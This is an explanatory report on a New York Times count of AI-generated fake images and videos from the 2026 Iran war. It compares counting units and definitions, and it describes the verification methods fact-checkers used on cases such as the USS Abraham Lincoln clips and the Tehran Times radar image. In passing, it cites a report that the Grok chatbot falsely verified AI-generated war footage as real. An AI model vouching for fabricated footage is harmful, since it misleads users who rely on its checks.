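# The New York Times count of AI-generated fakes in the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war

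## The Iran war and the count of more than 110 fakes

In mid-March 2026 The New York Times reported that it had identified more than 110 AI-generated fakes about the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which had begun on 28 February. Each was an image or video that someone had made or materially altered with generative AI and presented as a record of a real event. The newspaper found them on X, TikTok, Facebook and other platforms over about two weeks, and together they reached millions of people. The figure counts unique items, so a clip that thousands of accounts reposted is counted once.

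These findings come from independent reporting on the investigation, not from the Times article. The main account is *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, published by The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. It gives the total, the period, the main platforms and several examples, but very little detail on how the Times arrived at them.

### Two weeks of war with few reliable pictures

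The American and Israeli strikes of 28 February, which Washington called Operation Epic Fury, hit nuclear facilities, military infrastructure and Iran's leadership. They killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and Iranian state media confirmed his death early the next day. Iran struck back at Israel and at American sites in the Middle East. Within days, Iran was also targeting Gulf states and Israel had turned its attention to Lebanon, according to *AI on the frontlines*, an article from the European Broadcasting Union's verification network. The conflict has not ended. In early December 2026, the United States was blockading Iranian shipping, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

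Few people inside Iran could send pictures out. On the first day, internet connectivity was at 4% of its ordinary level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, which warned that the disruption would limit what outsiders could see of events on the ground (bne IntelliNews, *Iran plunges into near-total internet blackout as US-Israeli strikes continue*, 2026). Five days later it was about 1%, DW reported. CPJ's *How Middle East journalists report during internet blackouts* (2026) describes how journalists depend on satellite connections, encrypted messaging and smuggled footage during such shutdowns. In Dubai, the obstacle was the United Arab Emirates' strict rules on what people may publish. The EBU article mentions well-known Germans there who deleted material because they were unsure what the rules allowed.

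Commercial satellites filled part of the gap at first. Journalists at the Irish broadcaster RTÉ used images that the American company Vantor had captured on 2 March to establish damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and at the Ras Tanura refinery in Saudi Arabia. Then on 6 March Planet Labs, which operates more than two hundred satellites, put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. By 11 March it had lengthened the hold to fourteen days and extended it to all of Iran, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Arana (2026) reported for the news agency AFP, in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, that Vantor had restricted its images too. For much of the second week of the Times count, an analyst checking a claimed strike on an American base might therefore have to wait two weeks for an image. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with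 the Iranian government, published a supposed satellite image of a destroyed American radar installation in Qatar, which turned out to be a Google Earth image altered with AI.

According to Brookings, the Washington research institution, the supply of credible information generally lags behind demand, and false content circulates in the meantime. The same lag existed at the start of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, but AI-generated material made up only a small fraction of the misleading content online then. This lag therefore explains why people wanted pictures, but not why so many of the false ones came from AI in the Iran war.

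### What the tools could do by early 2026

A text-to-video model turns a typed description into a short clip, and an image generator turns one into a still image. Google's Veo, a widely used video model, could produce clips of up to eight seconds, according to *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, so anyone who wanted a longer scene had to join several clips. Well-known errors of earlier years, such as extra fingers, had largely disappeared, but street signs and place names often came out as nonsense. Background sound could be too quiet for the setting, and voices could be audible but unintelligible.

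According to The Decoder, virtually anyone could make a convincing war scene for little or no money. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, that AI tools now do in minutes what used to require professional video production (Copeland, *AI generated Iran war videos surge*).

AI generators let people who want to deceive work faster and choose what a fake shows. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the fakes on social media were mostly crude photo edits or mislabelled clips from video games, films and earlier events, Dale recalled in CNN's *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*. The people behind them had to find footage that roughly fitted the claim, but with a generator they could create a scene to match the day's news. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC Verify journalist who debunked fakes throughout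 the war, told CNN that the change had come in the last year or so, as the tools became much more widely accessible.

The fakes still varied a good deal in quality. A reporter for the Flemish broadcaster VRT examined a clip of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai, judged that an older AI model had made it, and compared the smoke and debris to a cartoon.

### What the fakes showed

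The fakes in the Times investigation included scenes of explosions in Tel Aviv and street attacks that never happened, and of protesting soldiers who do not exist. One video of missiles striking the Tel Aviv skyline spread especially widely.

Dale compiled a longer list in the same two weeks, though no published account establishes how much it overlaps with the newspaper's. The videos show panicked travellers fleeing an attack on a Tel Aviv airport, Iranian troops holding captured American special forces at gunpoint, an American convoy on Iranian soil, and a downed American plane on parade through Tehran. The still images include the US embassy in Saudi Arabia on fire and Khamenei lying dead under rubble. Khamenei was dead, but that picture of him was false, and nobody had publicly released a photograph of his body, as the Associated Press noted in a fact check that the San Mateo Daily Journal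 ran as *Misrepresented images spread after US and Israel strike Iran*.

The Times also observed that people usually film real combat from a distance and at night, while the fakes resembled Hollywood action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing hypersonic missiles. This is probably because witnesses film from wherever they happen to be standing, often after the first impact, and capture a flash on the horizon, whereas someone writing a prompt can put the camera in front of the target as the missile arrives. Fact-checkers noticed the same look in individual cases. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show A Real Fire On Board U.S. Destroyer*, listed unusually uniform smoke and an "overly smooth cinematic texture" among the signs that a clip of a burning warship was artificial.

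The contrast is persuasive for the fakes that people caught, but less reliable for fakes in general, because dull, dark, distant ones are harder to catch and so less likely to be collected. Some fakers did imitate plainer kinds of images. One video in Dale's list purports to be security-camera footage of Iranian military sites blowing up, and the altered image in the Tehran Times imitated a satellite photograph.

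### The USS Abraham Lincoln

The USS Abraham Lincoln, one of two American aircraft carriers in the region when the war began, drew fakes of nearly every kind. On 1 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the Islamic Republic's political system, claimed to have targeted it with four ballistic missiles, according to Shafaq News' *US rejects Iranian claims on USS Abraham Lincoln hit* (2026). US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, replied on X the same day: "The Lincoln was not hit. The missiles launched didn't even come close." It added that the carrier was still launching aircraft.

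Pictures of the USS Abraham Lincoln in flames spread at once. Tuquero (2026), in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln*, found that an X post claiming Iranian missiles had sunk the carrier gained 8 million views by midday on 2 March. She compared one of the circulating videos with press photographs of the ship. The real deck has empty space on both sides of its painted runway lines, but the deck in the video has none on one side, and the edge there is too clean for a missile to have blown the missing strip away. The planes in the water also had unrealistic shapes. In her first article she called the video fake without naming a technique, and ten days later she used it as an example in a passage on AI-generated imagery. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Iranian Missile Striking Or Sinking U.S.S. 'Abraham Lincoln'*, had less evidence about a clip that made the same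 claim. She cited two American denials and the absence of any sharper copy or second angle, which is good evidence that the event did not happen but weak evidence of how the clip was made.

The technical evidence was much firmer for one still image of the burning carrier. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found the logo of Google's Gemini chatbot in the corner, and a reverse image search detected SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google embeds in its AI models' output.

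Much of the other material was not made with generative AI. A second video that Tuquero examined had been online since 23 June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, and Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, concluded that it appeared to come from the military video game Arma 3. Real footage also circulated under false labels. Thai PBS's *Claim of Iran sinking US aircraft carrier* traced a supposed video of the Lincoln's sinking to a July 2020 fire on the USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship docked in San Diego for maintenance. On 13 March people were still sharing the footage as an Iranian attack, according to Alphonso (2026), in *2020 US Navy Ship Fire Shared As Iranian Attack On USS Lincoln*. Full Fact's *Old video of burning US ship shared with incorrect claims* dealt with the footage's use in an earlier claim of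 an attack on the same carrier. The oldest item was a photograph that an X user posted on 3 March as damage to the Lincoln. Payne (2026), in *Photo Does NOT Show Damage To The Deck*, established that it showed repair crews on the deck of the USS Forrestal in 1967.

The Forrestal photograph and the San Diego fire fall outside a count of AI-generated fakes, however many people they misled. NewsMeter's *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?* identified a harder case, an AI-generated video of a missile strike on a carrier that had been circulating since 27 August 2025, six months before the war. It is unclear whether the Times would have counted a clip older than the event it claimed to show, because independent reporting does not give the newspaper's rule for such cases.

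Iran repeated the claim on 25 March, this time saying it had used coastal cruise missiles, and 19FortyFive reported another American denial. In September, a clip that had been online since at least 17 March recirculated as supposed evidence of a new strike in the Sea of Oman. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*, found it very likely AI-generated. The Lincoln returned to San Diego on 8 October (Jackson, 2026, *USS Abraham Lincoln returns to San Diego after troubled 10-month deployment*). Seven weeks later, the commander of Iran's navy, Rear Admiral Shahram Irani, still maintained that a missile had hit the ship on the first day of the war and that the Americans had sought help from neighbouring ports with casualties and repairs. *Iran struck USS Abraham Lincoln on first day of war* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press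 TV, reports his remarks without supporting evidence.

The carrier spent seven more months at sea, so it did not sink, and serious damage is unlikely. Outsiders cannot rule out a minor hit as confidently. But Robert Farley, a national security scholar at the University of Kentucky, told Tuquero that people aboard the carrier and on nearby ships would have seen a strike. No such witness had come forward when she published. None of the pictures that fact-checkers traced supports Iran's account.

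### The count and the finding about its message

Retellings of the Times count usually add a claim about which side the fakes favoured. In the key points of its article, The Decoder (2026) says in one sentence that the newspaper identified over 110 fakes and that, according to the analytics firm Cyabra, the majority of them served pro-Iranian propaganda. Independent reporting contains no tally of the 110 items by side, though a reader of that sentence could easily conclude that someone had made one and found more than half in Iran's favour.

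Cyabra, an Israeli company that detects disinformation, did its own study of X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covered 28 February to 7 March, roughly the first half of the newspaper's period. The headline figures in *How Iran used AI to fight a war online* (Cyabra, 2026) are for accounts and views, so its "majority" cannot be used to calculate how many of the newspaper's more than 110 fakes were pro-Iranian.

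The Decoder also claimed that Iran appears to be deliberately using the forgeries as a weapon, and President Trump made a similar accusation. Neither the total number of fakes nor a majority among them can establish who made or directed the content. Dale found the motive behind many of the fakes hard to identify.

Independent reporting discloses the unit the newspaper counted, the approximate period and some of the platforms, but not how the Times reporters searched or what test an item had to pass. The search method matters because a team that starts from the work of known debunkers will find different items from a team that searches by keyword in Farsi or Arabic. To identify fakes, the reporters may have relied on watermarks, detectors (software that estimates the probability that AI made a file), outside experts or their own eyes, and they may or may not have left out doubtful cases. There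 is no breakdown into images and videos, or by platform, and no list that others could check.

Videos that mix real and AI-generated footage are also hard to count. The supposed security-camera video in Dale's list combines three clips that appear to be AI-generated with a real one from the year before. It could count as one item, three or none, depending on the rule, and it is unclear from The Decoder's account of the investigation which rule the Times applied.

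## What is counted: items, posts and views

The Times counted more than 110 unique items, with each image or video counted once. Most other figures about the war's fakes are numbers of posts or views. A post is one upload of an item by one account, so 300 accounts that upload the same clip produce 300 posts. A view is one display or play of a post, as the platform counts it, and one person can produce many.

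The same material can therefore yield very different numbers. If each of 110 items appeared in 50 posts, and each post drew 10,000 views, a researcher could truthfully report 110 fakes, 5,500 posts or 55 million views. These averages are invented, and real ones would be little help in converting one unit into another, because views vary so much from post to post. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, found the same night-time clip of an explosion in Tel Aviv in one X post with 1.4 million views and in another with about 50,000. Readers therefore can't work out the number of fakes from Cyabra's 145 million views or from the billion that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported.

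### One clip of missiles over Tel Aviv

BBC Verify found an AI-generated video that appears to show missiles striking Tel Aviv in more than 300 social media posts. Users had shared those posts tens of thousands of times. The Times counted items rather than posts or shares, so it would count this video once.

BBC Verify gave no view figure for the Tel Aviv clip. In the same article, it reported "tens of millions" of views for a fake video of the Burj Khalifa in flames and "hundreds of millions" for all the AI-generated videos and satellite images in its analysis.

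Alt News gives a partial view count for what is probably the same clip. It fact-checked a daytime video of several projectiles leaving trails of white smoke in a clear blue sky over Tel Aviv. An X user who claims to be a photojournalist posted it as real footage on 3 March, and that post alone drew about 3.8 million views. The match with the BBC's clip is inferred from the descriptions, and other fakes of strikes on the city were circulating in the same days, but those fit less well. The night-time clip shows a single projectile, as does a video that DW debunked, in which a missile hits one building. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), from ASL19, an organisation that works on internet freedom in Iran, describes missiles that fall like rain and make no sound when they land.

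Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, traced what appears to be the daytime clip to two linked accounts on Facebook and Instagram, which published it on 2 March. Their captions read like instructions to a video generator, and each ended by stating that the video was made with AI for entertainment. The next day an X user posted it with an Arabic caption that said Israel was burning. Another X account presented it as a massive Iranian attack, according to Alphonso (2026), in *Video Of Iranian Missiles Bombarding Tel Aviv Is AI-Generated*, and the Times of India used it in a video report. Lax (2026), in *‘Tel Aviv Destroyed’*, an article by a contributor to the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, adds that a former French ambassador to Israel fell for it.

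If the match is right, the clip counts as one item, with more than 300 posts, tens of thousands of shares and at least 3.8 million views. The view figure is a minimum because it covers only one of the posts. Pressing the share button passes on an existing post, while downloading the clip and uploading it again creates a new post with its own view counter. Counting every share as a post would therefore give tens of thousands of posts instead of the little over 300 that BBC Verify reported.

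AI Productivity's *Grok Falsely Verified AI-Generated War Footage as Real During Iran Conflict* puts the number of AI-generated videos of the war at more than 300, nearly three times the newspaper's total. The website probably mistook the 300 posts of a single video reported by BBC Verify for 300 separate videos.

### What the platforms count as a view

X counts views of a post, whether or not anyone plays the video in it. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees the post adds a view, whether on the home page, in search results or on a profile. People who look at their own posts add views, and someone who opens a post on a computer and later on a phone adds two. Advertisers can use a stricter measure. Google's *Twitter*, a help page for people who run campaigns, describes one that requires at least half of the video player to be on screen during two seconds of play.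 The same clip could therefore have two quite different totals on X.

Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024) sets out a shared definition of a view for Facebook and Instagram, both of which Meta owns. A view is one play of a video, or one appearance of a photograph or text post on someone's screen, including repeat appearances. In Meta's example, a person who looks at a photo three times in a day produces three views, where the older measure, impressions, recorded one. The change makes little difference to videos, but a fake photograph will show more views today than it would have before November 2024 for the same behaviour.

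None of this establishes how long content must be visible to count as a view. Meta does give a threshold for its quarterly list of the most popular material in Facebook's American feed. According to the guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, content must cover at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second, and people don't need to watch a video for it to count. In that list, Meta also credits views of reshared posts to the original. The public view counter under a video may follow different rules.

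TikTok has published less about how it counts views. Its glossary for advertisers defines video views as the number of times someone started playing the video, but that is an advertising measure. Winnin, an analytics company, writes that no detailed official documentation exists for the ordinary view count. It quotes wording from TikTok's website under which each start counts as a view but replays do not. On that reading, a person who lets a clip loop three times adds one view on TikTok and could add three on Instagram.

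A total for several platforms thus combines posts that appeared on a screen with videos that began to play. The platforms' counting rules also change. YouTube (2026) announced that from 24 August it would count a view from a video's first frame, including when the video starts by itself on the home page, so a war fake still circulating in September gained views more easily than it had in March. Both outside tools and the platforms themselves have also reported wrong figures. Emplifi, which sells social media analytics, acknowledged that its figures for video views on X could include the same views twice until it corrected them in August 2026. According to Tubefilter (2024), Facebook exaggerated its video viewership in 2015, which eventually led to a $40 million settlement.

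### Views and people

A fake "seen millions of times" may not have had millions of viewers. In an example from Meta's guide, someone who sees the same content every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. If the accounts that saw the 3.8-million-view post from Tel Aviv saw it twice on average, 1.9 million accounts saw it. The number of people could differ from that, because some people have more than one account and some accounts aren't run by a person.

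Platforms estimate the number of viewers, but outsiders usually cannot see these estimates. Meta's developer documentation, *Instagram Media Insights*, distinguishes views from "reach", an estimate of how many different users saw a post. Only an app with the account holder's permission can retrieve the reach of that account's posts, so a journalist examining a fake on someone else's account has to rely on views. Even adding up the reach of every post would not show how many people saw a fake, because someone who saw the Tel Aviv clip in three of its 300 posts would be counted three times.

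It is still very plausible that the fakes the newspaper counted reached millions of people in total. The Burj Khalifa video alone had tens of millions of views. Unless automated accounts produced many of those views, fewer than a million people would have had to see the clip more than twenty times each, on average, to produce even 20 million. But at least on X, some of the people reached may have only scrolled past the post.

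Some of the views went to posts that exposed the fakes. Sardarizadeh published daily threads debunking false material from the war, and Tal Hagin, an analyst who works with open sources, posted a numbered series on X labelling images and videos as AI-generated. A search for every copy of a clip will also find posts like these. BBC Verify's statement that the Tel Aviv video "featured in" more than 300 posts does not make clear whether the count excludes them. Any figure for how often people saw a fake presented as real should exclude them, because their readers saw the correction along with the picture. Community Notes, the context that X's users write and rate, create a similar difficulty because the view counter combines views from before and after a note appeared.

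The total leaves out other exposure. When someone forwards a clip in a private message, the people in that conversation may watch it without adding to any public counter. Instagram tracks how often users send a post to one another, but as a separate statistic. Its head, Adam Mosseri, recommended that statistic to creators, according to Tubefilter. X does not count people who are not logged in, who see a post embedded in a news article, or who see the clip on a broadcaster's program. Views can also be missed when a post is deleted. Alt News found an X post with a fake video of missiles over Dubai that had passed 100,000 views before its author deleted it, and a researcher who started a week later might have missed those views.

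A view total can overstate how many people a fake deceived and understate how many encountered it. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which error is larger.

### What qualifies as an AI-generated fake

Counting unique items avoids most of these problems, but someone has to decide which items qualify. The definition requires that generative AI made or materially altered the item, and that someone presented it as a record of a real event. A lot of material from the war is borderline on one of these criteria.

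The count excludes old footage with a new caption, since that deception needs no AI. Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) had identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images by 13 March, so a count of all false visuals would be almost three times as high as a count of the AI-generated ones. One of the old videos, which people passed off as Tel Aviv in this war, shows a warehouse fire in China in 2015. People had already misrepresented it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and had passed it off as Tel Aviv in October 2024.

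Video-game footage also stays out, because a game engine is not generative AI. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Texas governor Greg Abbott reposted a clip from the game War Thunder with the words "Bye bye" and deleted it after a Community Note identified the source. According to 404 Media (2026), the same three clips from Arma 3 circulated at the start of every new conflict for a decade. If that pattern held in 2026, game footage would add very few unique items to a total but possibly many views. A harder case on Full Fact's list is a video of an American B-2 bomber flying past a ship in the Persian Gulf, which the charity calls "digitally created". A cautious counter would leave it out until someone established that the creator used generative AI.

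Some pictures are real photographs that AI has changed. On 1 March, smoke rose near Erbil airport in Iraq after an attack, and social media users shared a picture of a huge blaze there, supposedly at an American base. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) compared it with the original, which shows the same scene with a far smaller fire and column of smoke. The background is authentic, but the picture belongs in the count because people shared it for the huge fire, which AI created.

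AFP's other example is less clear. A sharp photograph shows an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot has four fingers on each hand, and the file carries Google's SynthID watermark. Yet the encounter appears to have happened, because a video shows the same scene and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP also found a blurry version of the photograph that verification tools classified as real. Someone had apparently used AI to sharpen it. The picture should probably not be counted under the definition, because the alteration did not change what the photograph records. But sharpening can be material. In January 2026, after federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, an AI-enhanced frame from a genuine video led some users to mistake the phone in his hand for a weapon.

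A team that relied on watermarks would count both the blaze and the pilot. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* notes that SynthID cannot show whether AI generated a whole image or modified an existing one. Including authentic photographs modified with AI could change a total substantially, since anyone can run a war photograph through an enhancement tool.

The Israeli prime minister's official account posted a 72-second video in which Benjamin Netanyahu appears to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak, and calls on them to take to the streets. The footage is real, but VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking unit of Spain's public broadcaster, found that AI had generated the audio, as the EBU article reports. Netanyahu's office presumably approved the words, so this is not an impersonation, but the recording is still altered. Unless the post disclosed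 the AI voice, the video belongs in the count because it presents him as doing something he cannot do. Adding it would raise a total of 110 by less than one per cent, but it would matter more in a breakdown by side because it carries an Israeli message.

The makers of the Tel Aviv clip said openly that it was AI-generated. So did the TikTok user who published the Dubai clip on 2 March, two days before an X user described it as an Iranian drone strike on the American consulate. Each video became a fake, with no change to the footage, when somebody first presented it as real. It should then count as one item, and the views of the labelled original should stay out of any view total. X made a similar distinction on 3 March, when it announced penalties for paid creators who post AI-generated war footage without disclosing it. Experts told BBC Verify that creators were making money from such material.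 Excluding everything that had once carried a label would leave out one of the most widely shared fakes of the war.

The count excludes propaganda that nobody could mistake for real footage, such as Lego-style videos about the strikes on Iran. Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, describes these videos as well as AI-generated videos from the White House, some of which combine footage of American air strikes with popular video effects. A study of AI-generated propaganda would include such videos and therefore count more items than a study of fakes, possibly with a different balance between the two sides.

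Finally, anyone counting fakes has to decide when two versions are one item. ASL19 describes an AI-generated image of a missile, edited later to show a dedication on it to the victims of "Epstein Island". Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, found an Australian Facebook user sharing what purported to be a screenshot from a video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. Merging such versions is more sensible, because otherwise every crop, caption and screenshot counts as a new fake. If half of 110 items had one variant each, counting the variants separately would give 165.

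The opposite problem occurs when one file contains several fakes. In October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) examined a video that combined clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake content. Each play of a compilation adds one view, however many fakes the viewer sees.

### The CNN and Full Fact tallies

CNN's Dale reported that fakes which Sardarizadeh and other experts had identified as AI-created had drawn tens of millions of views in nearly two weeks of war. BBC Verify had reported hundreds of millions about a week earlier. The two figures almost certainly covered different material, because views accumulate and CNN's later figure would otherwise be the larger. The Burj Khalifa video alone could account for CNN's whole total, which suggests that the network added up a small set of examples or chose a safe minimum. Neither organisation published a list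 of the items behind its figure, so neither figure can be used to check the newspaper's 110.

Full Fact counted items, as the Times did, but used a much broader category. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reported that early in the war Full Fact had identified at least 20 widely shared images and videos that were false or misleading, including old footage. The 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images of 13 March total 23 items, about a third of which involved AI.

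Full Fact also listed 17 fact checks on the war, which are a different unit from items, posts or views. One covers several AI-generated images of captured American soldiers. Another concerns a genuine photograph of the British home secretary at a mosque in 2024, which people shared with a false story about Khamenei's death. Seven of the 17 deal with AI-generated or otherwise digitally made material.

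The gap between Full Fact's eight AI-generated images and the newspaper's 110 fakes doesn't show how many the charity missed, because Full Fact wrote up only some of the most viral posts and called its examples the tip of the iceberg. Its tally also has no entry for AI-generated videos, so it doesn't count the Tel Aviv clip, which appeared in 300 posts and drew millions of views.

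## How an image or video is identified as AI-generated

It is unknown how the Times reporters determined that AI had made or altered an item, but fact-checkers published their reasoning on many fakes from the same war. They had to determine whether a picture showed the event described in its caption and whether AI had produced it, and a method that answers one question often doesn't answer the other.

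### Visible errors, clip length and sound

Checkers usually begin by looking for things that a camera could not have recorded. Hagin told Tuquero that inconsistent lighting, distorted text and unnatural textures can still reveal a fake. In *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, Summers (2026) examined a video of a boy crying over the coffin of his father, an American soldier. Something like a tentacle hangs in front of the boy's mother. Neither a lens nor video compression could produce this, so such an error is close to proof that the video is fake. Odd lighting or overly smooth skin is much weaker evidence, because filters and poor cameras can cause both in genuine footage. People in this war also wrongly called authentic pictures AI-generated. A picture without visible errors may still be fake.

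Clip length is only a hint. Because of Veo's eight-second limit, checkers suspect a video that lasts about that long or consists of several such pieces. But witnesses also film short clips, and anyone can trim a long one before reposting it. A long continuous shot doesn't prove a video is real either, because some models can extend existing footage. For *Reality Perception Gap*, a test of detectors, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) cut each real video to the length of a matching fake so that nobody could tell them apart by duration.

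Unnaturally quiet or garbled sound can indicate that a clip is fake, but natural sound is weak evidence that it is real, because an uploader can take the sound from a real recording. If music has replaced the sound, a checker has no original audio to examine. The EBU article reports that VerificaRTVE noticed lip-sync errors in the Farsi video of Netanyahu. Another clue was that he is known not to speak Farsi, so a checker would have had less evidence if the same tool had altered a speech in Hebrew.

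### Earlier copies and real places

In a reverse-image search, the checker uploads a picture or a frame from a video to a service such as Google or TinEye, which looks for other copies online. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, used TinEye on a picture said to show the Burj Khalifa on fire and found that it showed the tower in fog in 2015. A copy from before the war proves that the caption is false, but it doesn't prove that the picture was made without AI.

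A search for earlier copies of AI-generated material is most useful when it leads to whoever made it. Malashenko (2026), in *FAKE Video Purported To Show Real-Life 'Moment Iran Destroyed U.S. Navy Fleet'*, traced a clip of a supposed attack in Bahrain to an account that had disclosed its use of AI. The video of the crying boy had appeared earlier on a Facebook page called Frontline Faith. Summers found at least 18 clips there of children weeping for dead soldier fathers, and in several of them the mother speaks the same sentence. Such a series is very strong evidence even without an admission. When a search finds nothing, the checker learns little, because new videos lack earlier copies whether they are fake or genuine.

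Maps and satellite pictures let checkers compare a scene with the real place. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*, examined a picture that an X account posted on 3 March as the wreck of an American early-warning radar. The picture shows a single octagonal antenna, but the real radar has three circular ones on a much larger building, according to Google Maps and an artist's drawing that the US Air Force published in 2017. The comparison proves that the picture does not show the radar, but not that AI made it. Thompson calls it fake without naming a technique, so a strict count of AI-generated fakes would have to leave it out.

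A picture that matches the map can still be fake, because a faker can start from a real image. According to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026), an X account impersonating the Chinese company MizarVision posted a black-and-white satellite view of burning oil tanks at the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar. The tanks match the real site on Google Earth, but someone had added the smoke, and the plumes were all at nearly the same stage, as if copied. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that most people would probably miss a small change because they know so little about satellite images.

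### Logos, SynthID and provenance metadata

Google's Gemini puts a small star in the corner of images it generates. Summers found the star on pictures of handcuffed American soldiers whom Iran had supposedly captured. A logo is strong evidence, though someone could paste one onto a real photograph to discredit it. A missing logo doesn't show that an image is real, because users can crop out visible watermarks, as PolitiFact noted during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

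Google embeds its SynthID watermark throughout an image, so cropping a corner doesn't remove it. A checker uploads the file to Gemini and asks whether it contains the watermark. Fact-checkers used this test on one of the most popular fakes of the war, a satellite picture of an Iranian airbase that appeared to show American missiles had hit a fighter jet painted on the ground. One post of it had more than 224,000 reactions when Islam checked the image for Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking site. An AFP article in the Taipei Times (2026) reports that the agency detected SynthID in the image and that Hagin had also noticed gibberish in the coordinates printed on it. VerificaRTVE used the same test on a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Iran's embassy in Austria had published.

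Detecting a SynthID watermark indicates that a Google tool made or changed at least part of a file. The scene may still be real, as it apparently was in the sharpened photograph of the American pilot in Kuwait. If the test finds no watermark, the picture may be genuine, or it may come from another company's generator or a free model on someone's own computer. The fact-checks that rely on SynthID do not give an error rate for it, so it is unclear how often the test misses a watermark after heavy editing or finds one that isn't there.

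Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that can name the camera or software that produced the file and list later edits. Under C2PA, an industry standard for such records, a digital signature shows whether someone has tampered with the record. A valid record that names an AI generator is very good evidence that AI made the file. A valid record from a camera is good evidence that a photograph is real, but the caption may be false. Most files have no such record, and those that do can lose it when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a platform that strips metadata. This probably explains why the published checks of the handcuffed soldiers and the painted jets relied on logos and watermarks instead.

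Newsrooms often rely on a supplier's reputation, but that can also mislead them. Der Spiegel removed several very likely AI-generated images from its Iran coverage, according to The Decoder. The images came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a platform of the Revolutionary Guards without labelling them as such.

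### The Tehran Times radar image

On 28 February the Tehran Times posted on X, without a picture, the Revolutionary Guards' announcement that they had "completely destroyed" an American radar in Qatar. A day later a satellite image that the newspaper had shared began to circulate, according to a BBC Verify account carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. The image put a "before" view of the site beside an "after" view of the wreckage. The newspaper's post had more than 950,000 views when DW examined it, and the image gained millions as it spread in several languages.

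The "before" view is genuine but shows the wrong country. DW matched it to a Google Earth image of the American naval base in Manama, Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025, in which the vehicles stand in the same positions. The match was enough to refute the caption, but not to establish whether the "after" view was a real photograph of damage in Bahrain.

AFP reported that a row of parked cars stands in identical positions in the authentic photograph and the manipulated one. The Google Earth image was taken more than a year before the supposed strike, so a real "after" photograph would show different cars in different places. The "after" image must therefore be an altered copy of the old one. Summers also noticed buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" view that are missing from the "before" view, and DW found that some structures had changed shape.

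A person with ordinary editing software could have done all of this by hand. The evidence of AI came from Google's SynthID tool, which reported that Google's AI had generated "all or part" of the image. DW also quoted results from ImageWhisperer, a detector, which described the debris as repetitive and the damage as inconsistent with the radar's construction. These results added little to the SynthID finding, and on their own would have been the weakest evidence in the case.

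The events behind the fake were at least partly real. Iran struck the base in Bahrain, and BBC Verify confirmed several videos of the attack. Genuine satellite images show damage there, including to a white dome that is visible in the fake, but the details differ from those in the fake. The radar in Qatar also appears to have been damaged. The ABC News analysis *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) cites a satellite image of 3 March in which the researcher Sam Lair identified debris from the radar's northeastern face and water from firefighting. Photographs that The Aviationist (2026) discussed in April show burnt components and wiring, but not whether the radar can be repaired.

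The Tehran Times therefore used an altered picture of a different base to illustrate a strike that probably happened. None of this evidence supports the claim that Iran completely destroyed the radar, but it would also be wrong to conclude from the fact-checks that Iran missed it.

Fakes of this kind need only a real aerial picture and an image generator, which Google briefly combined in July 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Launches New Satellite Image AI Tool, Alarming Researchers* (2026) describes a "create image" feature in Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and generate a picture of it within seconds. Journalists and analysts objected, and Google had paused the feature by the day after the launch, according to Brumfiel's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

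### The satellite imagery delays

Lair could examine the radar because Planet Labs had not yet begun to hold back images. Vantor does not share pictures of US military locations, according to Beaule and colleagues. Once Planet's two-week delay was in force, a fact-checker examining a similar claim might have been able to prove that the picture was fake but not to determine whether the strike had happened. Exposing the Tehran Times image took only an old picture of Bahrain, which anyone could still find on Google Earth. For a fake with no such original, recent satellite images might be the only good comparison.

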